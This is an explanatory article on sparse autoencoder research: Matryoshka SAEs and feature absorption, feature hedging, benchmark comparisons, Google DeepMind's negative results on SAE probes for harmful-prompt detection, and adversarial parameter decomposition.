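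He only proposed his other remedy, the adversarial meta-SAE, in a response to the absorption work. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote that work, replied that this was probably the wrong approach. He thought it relied even more on sparsity and on finding a single decomposition, which might not match how the data arise.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs borrow from a 2022 technique that trains an embedding (a list of numbers representing an input) so that its first few entries are useful on their own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the latents have a fixed order, and each of several increasing sizes m defines a sub-SAE made of the first m latents. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the sub-SAEs:

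$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert x - \left(f(x)_{0:m}\, W^{dec}_{0:m} + b^{dec}\right) \right\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here M is the set of sizes, and the last term is the same auxiliary loss as in BatchTopK. In the main experiment the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents therefore count towards all five errors, and the last 34,816 towards only one. This pushes early latents towards general concepts and lets later ones specialise.

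Two perpendicular unit vectors can illustrate the effect on absorption. The vector p represents the parent feature, "starts with E", and c represents whatever else is particular to "elephant", so the word's activation is p + c. An SAE with separate latents for p and c needs both to reconstruct this activation, while an SAE with a merged latent along p + c needs only one. Both SAEs reconstruct it with zero error, so ordinary SAE training favors the merged latent.

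We can now add a sub-SAE that contains only the parent latent. On "elephant", its squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires at strength 1, leaving c, and 2 if it doesn't fire, leaving p + c. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the total error every time the word appears. With BatchTopK, absorption can still lower the total error, but only if the latent it frees up reduces error elsewhere by more than this increase. Once the parent latent supplies p, the later latent only needs to supply c.

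Matryoshka training protects against absorption only if the parent and child are in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every sub-SAE contains both, and training favors absorption as much as in a standard SAE. The same is true if the child fires so strongly that the SAE learns it first.

The fixed order also matters. A reader suggested summing losses over the latents active on each input instead. Bussmann doubted that this would solve absorption, because an absorbed "starts with E" latent does not activate on "elephant" and so would be left out of the sum for that input.

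Nabeshima's version came out about a week before Bussmann's and drew the sub-SAE sizes at random for each batch. In a comment on it, Bussmann said he had been working on something very similar and suggested collaborating. Bussmann and Nabeshima became joint first authors of the ICML 2025 paper, written with Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, and flipped a coin to decide whose name went first. The paper compares random and fixed sizes on Gemma and finds little difference, with fixed sizes performing slightly better.

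### What the experiments found

The paper starts with a toy model of 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature can occur only if its parent does. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped activating when their child latents activated. In the Matryoshka SAE, they stayed active, and the decoder directions nearly matched the true features, with small traces of other features.

Nabeshima found a more natural example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent often didn't activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents and kept the general one intact.

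For the main test, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with six other types of SAE. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents, used BatchTopK to select the active ones, and were trained on 500 million tokens at L0 values from 20 to 320. To measure absorption, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each first letter directly from the model's activations. They then looked for words where the matching SAE latent failed to fire and a latent for the specific word fired instead.

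| At an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected, because absorption saves latents efficiently and the nested loss discourages it. At higher L0 values, both methods damaged the language model's predictions about equally. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

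Matryoshka SAEs also did well on concepts other than first letters, which are convenient to test but which few people need an SAE to find. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on data where profession and gender were correlated, then switched off the latents for gender to see whether the classifier got better at recognising profession. In another, they switched off the latents for one class and checked that only that class's classifier got worse. Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six alternatives on both tests. On 35 probing tasks, including sentiment and programming language, they beat BatchTopK at every L0 and were the best of all at low L0. A language model rated their latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK's.

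The paper also reports that on models trained only on chess or Othello, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types, and somewhat worse at high L0. It notes that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses up much of its capacity. Board features may also have less of a hierarchy to preserve. Still, this was one of the few tests on trained models where researchers knew which features an SAE ought to find.

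An earlier, smaller experiment also gave less clear results. For their December 2024 post, Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda trained one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents on layer 8 of the same model, at an L0 of 32. Its absorption rate was about 0.03, compared with up to 0.29 for BatchTopK. Probing results were mixed. Each larger sub-SAE contains all the latents of the smaller ones, so scores should have risen with each step up in size, but they didn't. The authors suspected that their method of choosing latents for the probe was the cause. The absorption rates aren't directly comparable with those in the later paper, because the layer, dictionary size and L0 all differ.

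### Feature hedging

The nested loss relies on small SAEs learning clean general features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that they often don't. An SAE with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other, which the paper calls feature hedging. Similar mixing occurs when L0 is too low.

The elephant example shows why. Suppose a fraction q of the inputs with the parent feature also contain the child, so the activation is p + c on those inputs and p on the rest. A sub-SAE has a single latent, with decoder direction d, which always fires at strength 1 when the parent is present. Its average error is

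$$(1-q)\,\lVert p - d \rVert^2 + q\,\lVert p + c - d \rVert^2$$

and the best choice is the average of the inputs, d = p + qc. With q = 0.2, this gives an error of 0.16, against 0.20 for the clean direction p. The parent latent fires on "elephant", as it should, but it also carries some "elephant" into every other word starting with E.

If the latent's strength can vary with the input, the best mixture has slightly more of the child, about 0.24 parts child to one part parent. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on this kind of data with q = 0.2 and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, since the latent fires equally often either way.

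To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent the features. So they measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, minus the shift expected by chance. In one case, the old latent that shifted most along a new latent for stylesheet links in HTML was one for "rel", the attribute that such links use.

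Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, though it never reached zero even at 65,536. Absorption, however, gets worse as dictionaries grow. The smallest sub-SAE in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging is severe. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption somewhat but introduces some hedging.

Their proposed fix is to multiply each sub-SAE's loss by its own weight, β. Extending the elephant example shows what this does. Add a full SAE that also contains a child latent, and give the one-latent sub-SAE a weight of β. If the parent latent still fires at strength 1 and the child latent can correct its errors on "elephant", the best parent direction is p + ac, where

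$$a = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}$$

With q = 0.2, the share a is 0.11 at equal weights and 0.05 at β = 0.25. But lowering β also cuts the extra penalty for absorption from about 1 to about 0.25, so setting it too low brings absorption back.

In an artificial model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained ten SAEs at each setting and found that giving each sub-SAE about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked well. This weighting beat an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on probing, feature splitting and one of the two concept-removal tests, while keeping absorption low. More equal weights did better on the other concept-removal test, for reasons Chanin and colleagues could not explain. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues had seen something similar when they weighted each sub-SAE by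 the number of latents it added. Predictions degraded less, but absorption and scores on the same concept-removal test got worse.

No single weight can suit every pair of features, because the right balance depends on how often the two features occur together. *HiPACE* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for how Matryoshka training changes absorption, but it needs the extra assumption that the smallest sub-SAE lines up with the parent feature, and hedging gives reason to doubt that assumption.

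A parent latent can also fire too weakly without going silent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) calls this "soft" absorption, in which both latents are active but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but were still prone to soft absorption.

### Benchmarks and later use

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with dictionary size. This isn't independent confirmation, because Karvonen and Nanda are authors of both papers and the Matryoshka paper took its tests and comparison SAEs from *SAEBench*, though *SAEBench*'s authors also include David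 Chanin, who led the work on hedging.

Results on synthetic data conflict. *SynthSAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best of five types at probing and at recovering the true features, despite poor reconstruction. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents had stopped firing. On the same synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ranked them last of four types at recovering features, with a similarity score of 0.375 at k = 100, against 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.825 for TopK. It used its own training settings and a different measure of recovery. TopK and BatchTopK are closely related, so the large gap between them suggests that the settings explain much of the disagreement between the papers.

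Several later papers try to fix limitations of Matryoshka SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that different runs will learn the same useful features, and introduces a way to make them more stable. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that nesting orders latents from general to specific but does not identify each latent's parent. Guessing parents afterwards from similarity, as Nabeshima did to draw trees of latents, can link latents that aren't parent and child.

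Matryoshka SAEs have also spread beyond text. *CFM* (2026) uses them with BatchTopK to find 8,192 visual concepts in six nested groups. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies them to data on users' choices. It describes nesting as "preventing feature absorption", which is too strong given the evidence from Gemma.

The largest adopter is Google DeepMind, whose Gemma Scope 2 covers every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind says that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. These SAEs select latents with JumpReLU, so nesting doesn't depend on BatchTopK. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the technical report, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*. They list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature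 splitting as an open problem, and say they are now less excited about research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs on real tasks.

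## Bussmann's views on the promise of SAEs, and his 2026 work on model parameters

Bussmann's experiments are among the main reasons to doubt that SAEs find a model's basic units, but none of his joint papers concludes that SAEs are useless. In the August 2024 post that introduced meta-SAEs, he and his co-authors argued that SAEs remain useful as one level of description, even if their latents break into smaller parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues went further in their ICLR paper of February 2025. They called dictionary size a subjective choice, advised users to pick the size that suits their task, and allowed that canonical units may not exist. Bussmann and his co-authors were more hopeful in the Matryoshka paper of March 2025, where they called their results "a positive sign" and blamed the failures of large SAEs on "myopic training objectives".

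The last two positions are compatible, because a large SAE can fail at something even if there are no right units to find. The Matryoshka paper mostly judged SAEs by concepts that people had chosen beforehand, such as a word's first letter. A latent for "starts with E" that misses "elephant" is a bad detector, whether or not first letters are basic units for the model. Better training can fix the detector without finding canonical units. A Matryoshka SAE also suits the February advice, since it contains dictionaries of several sizes for the user to choose from.

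The emphasis still differs. In February the trade-off between dictionary sizes was described as something users had to live with, but in March part of it was described as a training fault that researchers could fix. If the March view is right, the choice of size should matter less as training improves. Matryoshka SAEs made some progress towards this, because their lead over other SAE types grew with dictionary size.

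Instead of "doubling down" on a single decomposition, Joseph Bloom suggested combining SAEs with meta-SAEs, or keeping many decompositions and quickly working out which one is useful in context. Bussmann replied that the field needs either methods and theory that find more atomic features, or a fuller picture of what SAEs learn at different levels. He thought both were important.

Bussmann made his remark that low L0 is only a proxy in a discussion of stitched SAEs. He conceded that stitching wasn't a great way to improve the balance between error and L0. But it leaves each latent as interpretable as before, so he doubted that L0 mattered much in that case. If L0 is a weak guide to an SAE's value, one alternative is to test SAEs on a task people already care about.

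### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test. Neel Nanda, Bussmann's mentor and co-author, was on the team. The task was to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including those that contain a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

They compared two kinds of classifier on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe uses all the numbers in the activation vector, while an SAE probe uses only one or a few latents. They expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

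The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets with four jailbreaks. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

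Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so that the probe was not limited to a few latents. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With the SAEs trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. The SAEs were therefore discarding information that the task needed.

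SAEs did help in one way, by exposing differences between the two training datasets. A latent for question marks separated them well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the clean-up.

Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched it with simpler methods. According to Smith and colleagues, that study covered many datasets, and SAE probes won only rarely, mostly when many labels were wrong or perhaps when data were scarce. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's team write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong enough baseline. Their study isn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Nanda and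 Senthooran Rajamanoharan contributed to both.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to help explore puzzling behaviour, and they called Matryoshka SAEs a recent "optimistic sign" because of their progress on absorption and composition.

### Was it a fair test?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not have performed best. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. Another reader pointed out that a linear probe learns the benchmark's definition of harm directly, while an SAE may have found the model's own slightly different concept. A better test might be to predict what the model will do, such as whether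 it will refuse.

These are good objections to the comparison with a handful of latents. They do less to explain why the probe did worse on the reconstruction, where it could use everything the SAE had kept. A member of the DeepMind team also replied that the team hadn't changed priorities because of this experiment alone. They said that other practical tests had failed, that SAEs had known flaws such as absorption, and that the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery.

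Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable for controlling what a model relies on when no data isolate the unwanted part. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions but has learned to use gender as a clue. Researchers can find the SAE latents for gender and switch them off without examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. This matters for Bussmann's work because one of the tests that Matryoshka SAEs won also involved separating gender from profession.

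Much of the disagreement stems from what people had hoped SAEs would do. One commenter described SAEs as a form of unsupervised learning, closer to a clustering algorithm than to a way of finding a model's "true representational directions". Marks largely agreed and said he already treated them that way, but that people who had wanted a complete and accurate account of a model should revise their views a lot. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on this question, now has a note in which its author sees a shift away from that stronger view of SAEs. The ICLR paper's advice to choose a dictionary for the task fits the more modest view well.

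### The case against decomposing activations

Better SAEs might not solve the problem if activations are the wrong thing to decompose. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that studying one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations, which are patterns in the data, instead of features of the model, which its later computations use.

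Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve, but the model processes x and y independently. The curve will show up in the activations, and an SAE may find latents for segments of it, even though nothing in the model depends on the curve.

Useful computation also leaves by-products in the activations. In another of the post's examples, ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only the one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space that gives x². An SAE given only those ten activations can't identify which direction matters. In a large network with many such computations overlapping, the wrong directions might even look interpretable, because they would still be loosely related to the right task.

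The post also uses coloured shapes, much as Leask and colleagues did, to argue that the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Combined latents such as "blue square" are sparser when only one colour and one shape are present. But if three features from each of two groups are present together, separate latents need six activations and combined latents need nine. Which description is sparser therefore depends on the data, even if later layers read the features separately in both cases.

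This worry is stronger than the one in the ICLR paper, which mainly showed that SAEs of different sizes learn different latents. Even if every SAE learned the same latents, they could all be describing something the model doesn't use. The examples show that this can happen, but not how often it does in real models, and one of the authors agreed in a reply to a comment on the post that the argument isn't conclusive. Another reader objected that weights alone can't establish safety either, because someone who knew everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B would still need to know what A and B are to tell whether it is safe.

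The remedies suggested in the post include using information from several layers and decomposing the weights directly, an approach Apollo Research was then trying. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who gave feedback on the post, later worked on the method that Bussmann helped evaluate.

### Splitting weights into simple parts

In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Bussmann is one of eight authors. The paper gives his affiliation as MATS and doesn't mark him as one of its four core contributors.

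VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, V, and writes a proportional amount along another, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Unlike SAE latents, the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the model's actual weights.

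A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, with a value g between 0 and 1. Training then tests these estimates by ablation, which means switching parts off fully or partly. The multiplier applied to each subcomponent is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength, but if g is 0, it can take any strength from 0 to 1 and the model's output should hardly change. Some values of r are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the values that change the output most. The loss penalises these changes in the output, as well as having many important subcomponents on a token and having subcomponents that are important too often.

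The adversary catches errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so both look unnecessary. An adversary can switch off only the second, which raises the score by 3 and shows that both matter.

The same test should discourage feature splitting. Suppose VPD replaced one general subcomponent with ten near-copies, each handling a tenth of the inputs. The output would be correct with only the right copy active, but the adversary could turn on the other nine as well, making the output up to ten times too large.

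Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, and VPD used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 on each token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows why the adversary matters with the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895, and they seem to explain the prediction neatly by a female noun and a verb that takes an object. When the adversary controls the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph chosen to withstand the adversary needs 150 subcomponents and still gives a probability of only 0.443.

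The decomposition doesn't withstand a stronger adversary. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the divergence between its predictions and the original model's is 0.83, but after 320 steps it is 40.2. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The authors don't want complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary could add up small, harmless interference from parts the model isn't using. They also don't know how much robustness is enough, so their central claim, that these parts reflect the model's real mechanisms, remains partly open.

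### Bussmann's comparison with transcoders

The paper's contributions statement credits Bussmann with training the transcoders, the activation-based methods used for comparison, evaluating how well they reconstructed the model, and analysing feature splitting. He also drafted those sections. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Some transcoders covered one layer each, others wrote to several, and all used BatchTopK. The paper doesn't say that Bussmann has given up on SAEs.

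At the same sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained the usual way, to match each layer's output. This comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained on the final predictions, so the paper also tests transcoders trained that way. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations ("clean" input) or activations that include errors from earlier transcoders ("error-carrying" input). The table shows cross-entropy degradation for single-layer transcoders. Where several reported results share the same conditions, it shows the best one.

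| Method | Same condition as in training | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on error-carrying input | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD in the condition they were trained for but failed badly in the other. They had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors as well as to imitate the model. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that good reconstruction is not a reliable sign that an activation-based method has found the model's own computation. However, it comes from one small model, and from transcoders rather than SAEs.

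To test feature splitting, Bussmann matched output directions between decompositions of different sizes by cosine similarity, much as he and Leask had done for stitching. In single-layer transcoders with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the version with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in a version with eight times the capacity.

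The gap may overstate VPD's advantage, since its subcomponents vary a lot from run to run. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity of the closest output directions was 0.48, just under the 0.5 threshold for a match, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer. If many subcomponents have no match, few can have two. The paper reports similar results with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which partly answers this concern. The number of subcomponents in use is stronger evidence for VPD's advantage, because it stayed about the same as capacity grew eightfold, while transcoders used more latents as their capacity grew.

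The low similarity between seeds also means VPD hasn't found a unique set of units. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful decompositions, which is close to the ICLR paper's conclusion about SAEs.

VPD's practical value is also unproven. The authors edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA, a standard low-compute fine-tuning method, gave a better balance between success and side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only 10 examples, LoRA still did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. The authors had also picked a task that suited VPD, because several subcomponents dealt almost only with emoticons.
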